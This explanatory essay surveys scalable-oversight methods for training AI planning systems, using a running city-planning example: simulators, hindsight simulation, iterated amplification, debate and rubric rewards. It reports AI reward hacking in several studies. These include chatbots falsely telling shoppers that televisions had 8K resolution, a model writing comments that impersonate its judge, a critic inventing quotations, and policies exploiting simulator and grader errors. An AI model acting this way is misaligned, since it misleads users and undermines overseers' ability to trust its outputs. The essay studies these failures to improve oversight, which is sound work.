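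Indicators can also mislead when something unobserved affects both the early and the late result. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that the index will then overestimate the effect of a change. In older districts, for example, full shops after three years may predict low vacancy after twenty because residents' wealth causes both. A planning system rewarded on this index could fill the shops by offering free rent, which would not make residents wealthier.

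An index can still be a much better target than the raw early result. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for choosing which customers to target. A rule trained on the first months of revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing practice, while estimates from a surrogate index matched the results after 18 months. But large online platforms can find out which indicators work because they run at least 10,000 experiments a year. Even so, Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

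### What planning simulators compute

With a simulator, the system gets a calculated result instead of waiting for a real one, and it can try again as often as needed. Patel (2026) argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that being able to retry matters as much for RL as being able to check the result. AI models have improved more slowly at using ordinary websites than at programming, although it is easy to check whether an online order went through. He suggests this is partly because a thousand copies of a model can practise on identical copies of a piece of software, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page.

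Patel calls the missing property "grindability". Developers can create it for websites by building copies of them, but not for starting a company or winning an election, where results take months or years and nobody can rerun the same year with one action changed. City planning has the same problem. Patel also suggests that AI models might one day build their own simulations and practise in them, but he calls this speculative because the whole world is much harder to simulate than a game of Go.

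Planners have used simulators for decades. A standard transport model has four steps.

1. Estimate how many trips begin and end in each zone from its homes, jobs and shops.
2. Match starting points with destinations, with fewer trips between zones that are far apart.
3. Divide the trips between cars, public transport, cycling and walking.
4. Assign the trips to routes, recalculate journey times as the roads fill up, and repeat until no driver could save time by switching.

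The third step often uses the same formula as a reward model. Suppose a trip takes 20 minutes by car and 25 by tram, and every minute lowers an option's score by 0.1. The formula then predicts that 38% of travellers will take the tram. If the tram becomes five minutes faster, the prediction rises to 50%.

A land-use model predicts where households and firms will move as journey times and rents change. Planners can alternate it with a travel model, so that a new tram line attracts homes, the homes produce trips, and the trips change the journey times for the next simulated year.

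The forecasts are often badly wrong. In *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005), Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl compared forecast and actual traffic for 210 transport projects in 14 countries. Rail forecasts were too high by 106% on average, so the lines carried about half the expected passengers. Half of the road forecasts were more than 20% too high or too low. These figures are for the first year of operation, so forecasts for year 20 are probably worse. Some of the rail errors may come from promoters who wanted their lines built, and a city could avoid those errors by running its own simulator honestly.

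### Why optimization finds the simulator's errors

Purely random errors in a simulator mainly lead the city to expect too much from the plan it chooses. Suppose the true quality of plans has a standard deviation of 5 points, the simulator adds a random error with a standard deviation of 10, and the city builds the plan with the highest simulated score.

| Plans compared | Simulated score of the winner, above average | True quality of the winner, above average |
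|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 36.2 | 7.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 54.4 | 10.9 |

The city does get a better plan by searching more, but four-fifths of the winner's apparent advantage is error.

Systematic errors are more dangerous, because a system trained with RL can learn to produce plans that exploit them. In a widely used formula, journey time is the time on an empty road multiplied by 1 + 0.15 × (traffic / capacity)⁴. A road that takes 10 minutes when empty and carries 1.5 times its capacity takes 17.6 minutes. If the city widens it by half, a simulator that keeps traffic fixed will show a journey of 11.5 minutes. But if traffic also grows by half, as Duranton and Turner's estimate for interstates suggests, the journey will take 17.6 minutes again. A system trained on this simulator would be rewarded for saving about six minutes with every such widening, even though the widening would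 save nobody any time and would take land from homes and the meadow.

Researchers discovered that some simulators wrongly ignored how traffic responds to new roads, and better simulators now include this response. Training on a better simulator then favours plans that benefit from errors nobody has found yet. The city can score each plan on several simulators and use the lowest score, but as with a panel of reviewers, this helps only if the simulators make different mistakes.

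### Judging after seeing simulated results

Simulated results can also help people judge. In RLHF, an evaluator has to guess how an output will turn out, and the output itself can make that guess too optimistic. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) have a model simulate what happens next before they ask for the judgement.

The researchers trained chatbots to advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each case the chatbot had a table listing the price and eight features of each of three options, and the user had to ask about them. A user who bought something that lacked a required feature scored −1, and one who bought nothing scored 0. Otherwise the score, called true utility, was the lowest price of a suitable option divided by the price the user paid. Someone who paid $1,500 for a suitable television when the cheapest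 suitable one cost $1,200 would score 0.8.

During training, AI models played the users and the evaluators. On the shopping task, one chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its users' true utility was −0.71. In one example, a chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when neither did. A chatbot trained with simulated hindsight had an average rating of only 0.41, but its users' true utility was 0.18. Using a weaker model as the simulator lowered that utility only to 0.12.

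The researchers then had 200 people use shopping chatbots trained in each way.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the advice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A city could show reviewers a simulated flood in year 20 before they choose between plans A and B. Drawing attractive public squares to distract from bad drains would then help the system much less. But no table lists the effects of a city plan the way one can list whether a television has 8K resolution.

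The plan also gives the system a way to exploit the simulator. Liang and colleagues argue that their chatbot has no incentive to do this, because the simulator doesn't need the chatbot's words as input. A city simulator does need the plan as input to predict the plan's effects. RLHS could therefore stop the system from overselling a plan, but the system could still earn a high reward for plans whose effects the simulator predicts wrongly.

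The simulation has to be long, too. Liang and colleagues prove that if evaluators see results up to year N, the resulting error in comparing two options is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × R / (1 − γ),

where R is the range of possible yearly rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a range of 1, the entire future is worth at most 20 points. The error could be as large as 14.7 points if evaluators see five years, 6.8 if they see twenty, and 1.5 if they see fifty.

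### Testing on old plans

A city can check an indicator or a simulator by back-testing, as Athey and colleagues did with the job-training programme. The city predicts the results of old plans using only what people knew when the plans were drawn up, then compares the predictions with what happened. Suppose the city has 20 pairs of districts from the 1970s, and the simulator picks the district that turned out better in 15 of them. Random guessing would get at least 15 right only about 2% of the time.

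The test is fair only if the predictions are made without knowledge of what happened. If the simulator uses a language model to predict how residents will behave, the model's training data may include accounts of the districts, as it would for Pruitt-Igoe. The city can check for this by comparing accuracy on famous and obscure districts, or by changing the districts' names and mirroring their maps. If accuracy falls from 18 out of 20 to 11 when the districts are disguised, most of the model's answers probably came from memorized outcomes.

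Numbers can also leak later knowledge into a back-test. A back-test of a 1956 highway plan is unfair if the simulator uses the elasticity of 1.03, which comes from traffic counts made between 1983 and 2003. A simulator that receives the actual population of St. Louis in 1970 will correctly predict empty flats at Pruitt-Igoe, but the planners of 1950 had only forecasts, so the simulator should use those instead.

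Repeated testing is a less obvious leak. If developers try 20 useless versions of a simulator on the same 20 pairs, the chance that at least one version gets 15 or more right is about 34%, assuming the versions guess independently. Developers can guard against this by setting aside some old plans and testing on them only once, at the end.

Even a fair back-test covers only plans that people drew and built, while RL may produce very different ones. The city can partly make up for this by building one phase of the new district and checking the simulator's forecasts for its first few years. Suppose the simulator predicted an average journey of 14 minutes in year 3, but residents take 19 on average. If its forecasts for districts designed by people are usually only a minute too low, the system has probably learned to exploit an error in the traffic model. The city can then correct the model before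 it builds the rest, but it would learn very little about the flood forecast from three dry years.

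## Breaking the judgement into smaller questions

Nobody on the council can judge whether the riverside district will flood over the next fifty years, but almost anyone can see from a drawing whether a courtyard is paved. Iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for tasks without a training signal, builds the large judgement out of small ones like this. It is an early example of scalable oversight, a group of methods that help people supervise systems whose work they cannot judge unaided.

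OpenAI named two assumptions behind this approach. The first is that a person given a piece of the task can split it into clearly smaller parts. The second is that people can do the smallest parts, such as telling whether one line in a computer's log file looks suspicious.

### How iterated amplification works

In this method, a person, H, works with several copies of a model, X, that learns to answer questions. Christiano and colleagues call this team Amplify(H, X). When the team gets a question, H asks X a smaller question, reads the answer, asks another, and after a few rounds writes an answer to the original question. X then trains to give the team's answer by itself. Once X has improved, the team can answer slightly harder questions, and X trains on those answers too.

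Suppose the question is whether the district will flood in a severe storm. H might ask how much rain such a storm brings, how much of the ground is roofed or paved, how much water the drains can carry, and where the water goes when the drains are full. At the start of training, X answers at random, so H can only answer questions that need no help, such as whether a courtyard is paved. X learns to answer those. H can then work out how much of a block is paved by asking X about each courtyard, and X learns to answer questions about blocks. Many rounds later, X may be able to answer questions about the whole district.

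H never has to work through all the small questions behind a large one. If every question splits into five and the smallest are six levels down, there are 15,625 of them (5⁶). But H asks only five, because X has already learned to answer questions at the level below.

X still needs far more examples than a person has time to produce, so a second model, H′, learns to do H's part. Four processes run at the same time.

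1. H and X answer questions together, and the program records every subquestion H asks and every answer H writes.
2. H′ trains to predict those decisions.
3. H′ and X answer many more questions together, without the person.
4. X trains by supervised learning on the questions and answers from step 3.

H′ should need much less data than X, because it only learns how to split questions and combine answers.

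X learns what counts as a good plan from how H combines the answers, not from a formula. Combining them usually involves values as well as facts. If H decides that plan A's extra homes justify the flood risk, X learns H's opinion. Splitting the question gives H better facts for that decision, but H still has to make it.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles whose answers a computer can check. In one, a list links each of 64 numbers to another, and the task is to find where a chain of up to 63 links leads from a given number. To follow 20 links, the team asks X where 10 links lead, then where 10 more lead from there. Five such halvings reduce even the longest chain to single links, which the program looks up in the list.

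| Puzzle | Examples of splitting and combining |
|---|---|
| Follow a chain of links through 64 numbers | 7,000 |
| Work out a variable's value from 64 definitions | 6,000 |
| Find the label that belongs to a point's group | 20,000 |
| Find the shortest route between two points in a network | 24,000 |
| Add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |

X learned all five puzzles without seeing the correct answers. It needed modestly more training steps than a model trained on those answers, and about twice the computation per question.

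The comparison model needed tens of millions of correct answers, so the saving in human time could be very large. At five minutes each, 24,000 examples would take a person about 2,000 hours, or one working year, while ten million would take more than 400 working years.

In these experiments, however, a hand-written procedure, not a person, split the questions and combined the answers. The results therefore do not show whether people can split real questions well or whether a model can learn how they do it. Christiano and colleagues listed this among their simplifications and expected realistic tasks to need many more examples. They also pointed out that the training questions have to cover every subquestion that might come up. This was easy for the puzzles, but a city would have to assemble suitable questions about drains, soil, traffic and much else.

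### When one wrong answer is enough

In the experiments, the team was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, because it needed several answers to all be right. The loss can be large when there are many questions. Suppose the flood question depends on 100 small questions, X answers each correctly 99% of the time, and a single wrong answer spoils the conclusion. If the errors on different questions are independent, all 100 answers are right only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

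The city could ask three models each question and take the majority answer. This helps only if the models make different mistakes.

| Correlation between the three models' errors | Chance that all 100 majority answers are right |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 97% |
| 0.1 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 39% |
| 0.95 | 37% |
| 1 (identical) | 37% |

The middle rows use a formula from *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a study of juries of AI models. On one benchmark, the study found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 in juries of copies of one Qwen3 model, and of 0.66 to 0.71 in juries of MiniMax models. Different models also share many mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three judged 89.61% of answers correctly, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. A city would gain more from a rain gauge or a hydrologist than from extra models.

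The 37% is pessimistic, because most small errors would not make the conclusion wrong. A wrong answer about one courtyard hardly changes the district's total. H can also ask for the same fact in two ways and decline to answer if the results conflict. The hand-written procedure of 2018 similarly returned a question mark when the answers were inconsistent.

### A flood that no single block causes

The conclusion can be wrong even if every small answer is right. Suppose the district has 40 blocks of one hectare each. A severe storm drops 50 millimetres of rain in an hour, which is 500 cubic metres per block. Half of each block is roofed or paved, so 250 cubic metres run off and the gardens absorb the rest. The planning system then paves another tenth of every block for parking.

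| Cubic metres per hour | One block | All 40 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Runoff before the extra paving | 250 | 10,000 |
| Runoff after the extra paving | 300 | 12,000 |
| Capacity of the block's drain, or of the shared channel to the river | 400 | 11,000 |

If H splits the question by block, X will correctly report for each of the 40 blocks that the drain can carry the water. But if all 40 add the paving, the shared channel overflows by 1,000 cubic metres in an hour, enough to cover a hectare of low ground 10 centimetres deep. Checking the blocks in pairs would not reveal this, because any 20 of them could add the paving without causing a flood.

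Asking about the total would reveal it at once. In OpenAI's example of defending a computer network, the person similarly considers how attacks on the servers and attacks on the routers might interact, as well as considering each separately. A city could make it a rule to add up the demand on everything that blocks share, such as the channel, the main road and the school. This works for shared things that planners know about, but contact between neighbours might depend on a combination of entrances, shops and bus stops that nobody has thought to examine together.

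Some of the smaller questions will also remain hard to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that existing methods have no good way to combine uncertain answers whose errors are related, such as those from the ten flood studies that used the same rainfall forecast.

### Can small pieces add up to understanding?

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that many brief efforts can produce deep understanding. He imagines workers who each live for one day, start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a calculus-based technique for training neural networks, when none of them lives long enough to understand it.

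Their notes might together form a system that does understand it, but the workers would then be following steps whose purpose they could not see, so their good intentions would not guide the result. Yudkowsky calls this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who produces Chinese text by following rules without understanding the language.

Christiano agreed that these were legitimate difficulties, but said he did not assume a system made of well-meaning parts must be well-meaning. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He thought the real disagreement was about how far thinking can be split up, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks. The 2018 paper also points out that organizations often outperform individuals, and that the team only has to do slightly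 better than X for X to have something to learn.

City planning offers some evidence both for and against dividing a judgement into smaller questions. Planning offices already divide work between traffic engineers, hydrologists and architects, and get better results than one person could. But to foresee that the galleries at Pruitt-Igoe would attract gangs, somebody would have had to consider the lifts, the tenants' daily routes and the lack of supervision together. Giving each person a month instead of a day would help, but Yudkowsky notes that the training would then produce too few examples.

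Models can learn to split tasks, at least where they can check the final result. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) studied models that write short programs to divide a task and call a language model on the parts. The trained models could handle new kinds of task if the language model could already do the parts.

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) trains a model to split its task among copies of itself. The subtasks it invents have no known right answers, so it also learns to write criteria for grading them. On two sets of text-based tasks, it scored 5 and 13 points higher on average than other strong systems. But a program can check the final outcome of those tasks, which shows whether the splitting worked, while a city would have to wait decades to see how its plan turned out.

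### Optimizing against the assisted judge

Christiano and colleagues used supervised learning in their experiments but expected many important applications to need RL. With RL, the team would score plans instead of writing answers, and X would train to get higher scores. Goodhart's law could then apply to the team's judgement as it does to a single reviewer's.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) describes this version. In the comments, Wei Dai asked whether long training would eventually find answers that fool the assisted judge, and then make them more common. Suppose one plan in a million fools the team. A system that tries a million plans has a 63% chance of producing at least one such plan, and the high reward will lead it to produce more like it.

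William_S agreed, and thought imitation had the same problem if H is free to search for the highest-scoring answer. He thought the judge might solve the problem by examining each plan more thoroughly as the number of plans grows, or by rejecting many good plans to avoid accepting a bad one. Neither approach had been shown to work. Dai suggested picking at random from the better plans, as a quantilizer does.

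Yudkowsky explains why such errors are easy to exploit. Checking that a program solves a Rubik's Cube is much easier than checking that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending phone signals. Similarly, a judge can count the 8,700 homes in a plan more easily than it can confirm that the plan contains no hidden harm. Christiano's answer was to give the overseer insight into the weaker model's thinking as well as its output, which he considered a hard problem in itself.

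The planner may also learn to look further ahead than its judges. Suppose the judges can follow a plan's effects for five years, and training has taught the planner to avoid harm within that time. If the planner later becomes able to plan fifty years ahead, it could propose something that causes harm in year 20, and the judges would approve it.

One reply is that the planner and the judge's assistant can be the same model, trained on the same data for two jobs. Whatever helps it predict distant effects when planning should then also help when evaluating. This is a reasonable default assumption, but the model might use knowledge in one job that it doesn't use in the other. The city could look for this gap by checking whether the planner's layouts avoid a flood risk that the assistant fails to mention when H asks about the same site.

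### Debate and recursive reward modelling

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, follows only one path through the tree of questions. One AI system says the district will not flood. Another replies that the shared channel is too small. The first says it can carry 12,000 cubic metres an hour, and the second says 11,000. A person can settle the dispute by checking the channel's dimensions. If each question splits into five and there are six levels, the debate needs six choices of what to dispute next instead of 15,625 answers. If honest arguments are easier to defend, training both systems to win should make them more honest.

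In iterated amplification, independent copies of X answer the subquestions, while in debate the answers come from systems that each defend a side. Defending a side gives them an incentive to find each other's mistakes, but also to mislead the judge.

Recursive reward modelling extends RLHF by using AI assistants to help people judge. The city would first train assistants on tasks that people can judge, such as estimating runoff or finding errors in a traffic calculation. People would then use these assistants to score whole plans, and a reward model would learn from their scores. The planner trained with this reward model could then assist with harder judgements. As with amplification, an error by the first assistants can affect every later stage.

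### What the tests resemble

To measure whether a method improves judgement, researchers need questions with known answers. Tests built from these questions differ in what the judge lacks, so they resemble different parts of city planning.

| The judge has to decide | The judge lacks | A similar question about a city |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer about an unseen story is right | The text | Does an unread survey report a flood risk? |
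| Whether a visible program or solution is correct | Skill | Is this traffic calculation right? |
| Which claim about an unfamiliar subject is true | Background knowledge | Will this soil absorb a severe storm? |
| Which of two plans is better | Agreed criteria, and the results | Do 500 extra homes justify the flood risk? |

None of the experiments below covers the last row.

An early test of splitting used novels, which are too long for a reviewer to read for every judgement. In 2021 OpenAI researchers trained a model to summarize short passages, then summarize the summaries until only one remained. People could judge each step without reading the book. A few of the final summaries were as good as typical human ones, but most were much weaker and often read like lists of events. The first step can drop a clue in chapter 2 that matters only in chapter 30, because a short passage doesn't show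 which details will matter later. Similarly, the paving in one block looks harmless to a reviewer who doesn't see the total.

In 2022 Bowman and colleagues had non-experts answer difficult questions with help from an unreliable model. The pairs did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) and suggest that people may have deferred to the model only on the factual questions they couldn't answer themselves. Conversations that led to correct answers were shorter (4.5 turns versus 5.6), and people were most accurate when they asked the model nothing.

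This strategy can look like good oversight. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, getting 55% right alone. The model gets 70% right on every kind of question. If the person answers what they know and accepts the model's answer on the rest, they get 82% right (40% + 0.6 × 70%). But they catch none of the model's errors on the questions they couldn't already answer. A council using this strategy would accept every flaw outside its own knowledge.

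Recchia and colleagues then gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from the invented language Lojban. Every freelancer saw a model's answers and could research them online, and half also got research guidance from the model. The guidance gave no overall advantage. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. The researchers did not test longer debates.

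### Debate with hidden and visible evidence

Debate has helped most reliably when the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate questions about long passages. AI judges answered more accurately when the debaters had trained to win. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not improve the judge's accuracy.

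But debaters who quote a hidden text mainly supply missing evidence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the text. Another 2024 study found smaller gains on mathematics, coding and logic.

Elasky and colleagues therefore showed the judge everything. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In three of five pairings of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with a critic than when only the solver defended its answer. The other two pairings showed no clear difference. The score gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers.

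The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarizing them. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. These conditions are a hypothesis because they are based on only five pairings, but a city could test for both before relying on a critic.

### Does debate survive training?

Improving a fixed judge's accuracy is easier than keeping it accurate while a model trains to win its approval. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. A model wrote solutions, and a weaker model judged whether each final answer was right. In the debate version, the stronger model also played a critic, which earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution.

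| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Verdict of the weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Verdict after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Automatic check against the right answer | 77.3% |

The critic helped more later in training. Without it, the model's accuracy fell after its peak while its reward kept rising. The model learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. This would matter a great deal to a city, because it could not measure a plan's true quality to decide when to stop training.

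The critic had a word limit. In early experiments without one, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Even with the limit, it seldom conceded by the end, although the researchers had told it to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations, and letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues believe that a critic will usually learn to fool the judge unless designers restrict it. A limit of 150 words may leave enough room to point out an arithmetic slip, but it leaves very little to explain how forty car parks, each harmless alone, together cause a flood.

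They also warn that the result may not hold for tasks that involve value judgements or have no clear right answer. A judge can rework a step in mathematics to find out who is right, but can't check a claim about how residents will live in 2060 that way.

### Debate with human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to a council's. Each of 507 people chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical subject, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of them started with a false belief about the subject.

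| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One judge, a single AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Several judges, debate and a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped people overcome false beliefs, while a single adviser did not. But 57.6% accuracy is still a poor basis for approving a plan, since a coin toss would be right half the time. The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

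AI judges benefited less consistently. Without an assigned false belief, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. When AI judges with similar starting points discussed their verdicts, a correct minority gave in more often than an incorrect one, whereas in more varied panels the incorrect minority gave in more often. A city that used debate would therefore do better with varied human judges than with a panel of similar models, but people can judge only a small fraction of the plans that RL produces.

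### Checking whether the parts add up

A city can look for interactions it has missed by splitting the same question in two ways. One team assesses each block separately, and the other follows the rain from the roofs to the river. In the paving example, the first team would report no problem and the second would find the overflowing channel. A disagreement shows at least one team has missed something, although agreement does not prove both are right.

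The city can also plant flaws that arise only from a combination of parts, such as extra paving in every block that overloads a drainage channel, or three housing sites that together overload one school. If the team finds 29 of 30 undersized drains but only 6 of 30 overloaded channels, it is probably splitting the question badly.

Specialists can look for harms that nobody thought to plant by examining some approved plans as a whole. Suppose the team approves 100 plans, and a hydrologist who models the entire district finds that 3 out of 20 chosen at random would flood. The best estimate is that 15% of the approved plans would flood, but the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. As with a written reward, if scores rose while audit results got worse, the planner would be exploiting its judge, in this case with plans that look safe in every part the team checks.

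## Training on rubrics and on tasks that can be checked

The 2018 argument rested on the assumption that the training signal has to teach a planning system everything about good plans. This was reasonable then, because the models in Christiano's experiments were trained from scratch. The training data of a language model in 2026 already includes hydrology textbooks, studies of how new roads fill with traffic, and decades of planners' criticism of their own mistakes, including Pruitt-Igoe. If someone asks about building over a flood meadow, the model will probably advise against it.

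The strongest challenge to the argument is that a model may already have learned most of what makes a plan good. If so, the training signal only has to bring that knowledge out, and a rough signal might be enough. Developers try to do this by having a model grade outputs against written criteria, or by training on tasks that a program can check and hoping that the skill transfers to tasks that nobody can check.

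### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an output. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a small language model on about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. A stronger model wrote a separate rubric for each question, using a good answer as a guide, and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

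During training, the small model wrote 16 answers to a question, and another model, the grader, decided which criteria each answer met. The reward for RL was

(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but a safe answer is about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is harmful. The rubric has 22 points for what the answer should contain. Five are for using the formula, five for recommending about 150 units, and four for explaining why the doctor should correct only part of the problem at first. An answer that simply recommended 780 units would lose at least nine points.

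In another version, the grader read the rubric and gave the answer one overall mark from 1 to 10. This version did best. The researchers compared it with other training signals on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Experts' answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| Overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
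| Overall mark, comparing with a good answer | 31.7% |
| Overall mark, using a rubric that a model wrote unaided | 32.0% |
| Overall mark, using a rubric that doctors wrote | 34.8% |
| Overall mark, using a rubric that a model wrote from a good answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly helped, but HealthBench itself uses rubrics, so it favours models trained on them. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers, is a better check. On it, models trained with rubrics scored up to 7% higher in relative terms than models trained on an overall mark alone.

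A model wrote less useful rubrics when it had no good reference answer to work from. A city would have the same difficulty, because nobody has a reference answer for the riverside district. Including pitfalls in the rubrics made no difference to the score, which was 37.2% either way. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that good pitfalls are hard to write because the writer has to anticipate how the model will go wrong.

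### A rubric for the riverside district

A planner might write the following rubric for the district, using the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards*: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.

| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has at least 8,700 homes | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Has an average daily journey of 15 minutes or less | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
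| Explains how the district will cope with a severe storm | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Includes a place where neighbours can meet | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Avoids putting the school beside a busy road | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| Score | | 1.00 | 0.84 |

A grader using this rubric will detect a shortage of homes, long journeys or a badly placed school, but not that plan A is likely to flood. Plan A meets the storm criterion by including a page about pumps, even though it puts buildings on the meadow. It meets the criterion about neighbours by including a community room that nobody passes on the way home.

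Better wording would fix both problems. If the storm criterion required the plan to leave the meadow open, plan A's score would fall to 0.77, below plan B's. If the criterion about neighbours also required most residents to walk through a shared courtyard or staircase to reach their doors, plan A would score 0.60. The grader can check both features on the drawings, so the city doesn't have to wait for a flood. A delayed downside is therefore much less of a problem once somebody knows which feature of a plan causes it.

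A language model could probably write these better criteria, because hydrologists and critics have published the relevant warnings. But published opinion can be wrong. For example, a rubric based on early reviews of Pruitt-Igoe might have rewarded its lifts.

The weights are still value judgements, as they are in a hand-written reward.

### Errors by the grader

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, some of whom had worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested how models exploit this kind of reward. They trained the same small model with a weak grader and with a strong one. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used. A panel of three leading models then graded the answers from both versions against the same rubrics.

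At regular points in training, the researchers looked at criteria for which the model had just started to receive credit. They calculated how much of this new credit all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credit that the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
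| New credit that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |

With the weak grader, the reward kept rising after the panel's scores levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical model peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

The graders made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated something as stated when it wasn't, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. For example, a weak grader might accept a plan that provides access for fire engines when the criterion requires both fire access and storm drains. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistake, but only about a seventh as often.

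### Faults that the rubric leaves out

A better grader cannot penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong grader to the model they started from. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them.

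The panel also scored several qualities from 1 to 7 without using the rubrics. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include and only 9% to things it should avoid. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

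The study does not prove that this imbalance caused the decline, because the researchers did not rebalance the rubrics and train again. The judges that worked without rubrics were also AI models, which could share mistakes. But city planning would be vulnerable to the same problem, because it is easy to list what a plan should contain, such as a school, a clinic and a section on storms, and much harder to list every way it could go wrong.

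Researchers have proposed several fixes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so the model cannot keep optimizing for the same list. Removing 30–50% of the criteria worked best, and a stronger judge gave the resulting answers higher marks on new kinds of question. *RubricArmor* (2026) finds and repairs defects in the rubrics before training begins. Unlike dropout, this search might supply a criterion that nobody wrote, if the model doing the search knows about the harm.

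Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell, without asking a panel, when to stop training. They have the model write answers with the rubric in front of it, then calculate how likely it is to write the same answers without the rubric. That likelihood rises as the model learns what the rubric requires. With the weak grader, it stopped rising at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the reward kept going up. A city could use this test as an inexpensive way to detect a bad grader. It would not reveal a missing criterion, because it only measures how well the model has learned the rubric.

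### Training on tasks with known answers

The other approach trains a model on related tasks with known answers, which avoids grading plans during training. A city could train a model to predict the depth of past floods from maps, or the traffic on a new road from the plans for it. Records contain the right answers, so a program can compute a verifiable reward. The city would then ask the model for a plan and hope that the model's understanding of water and traffic carries over.

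In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. If so, a city should do as much of the training as it can on checkable tasks like flood prediction. How much this would improve the plans is still an open question.

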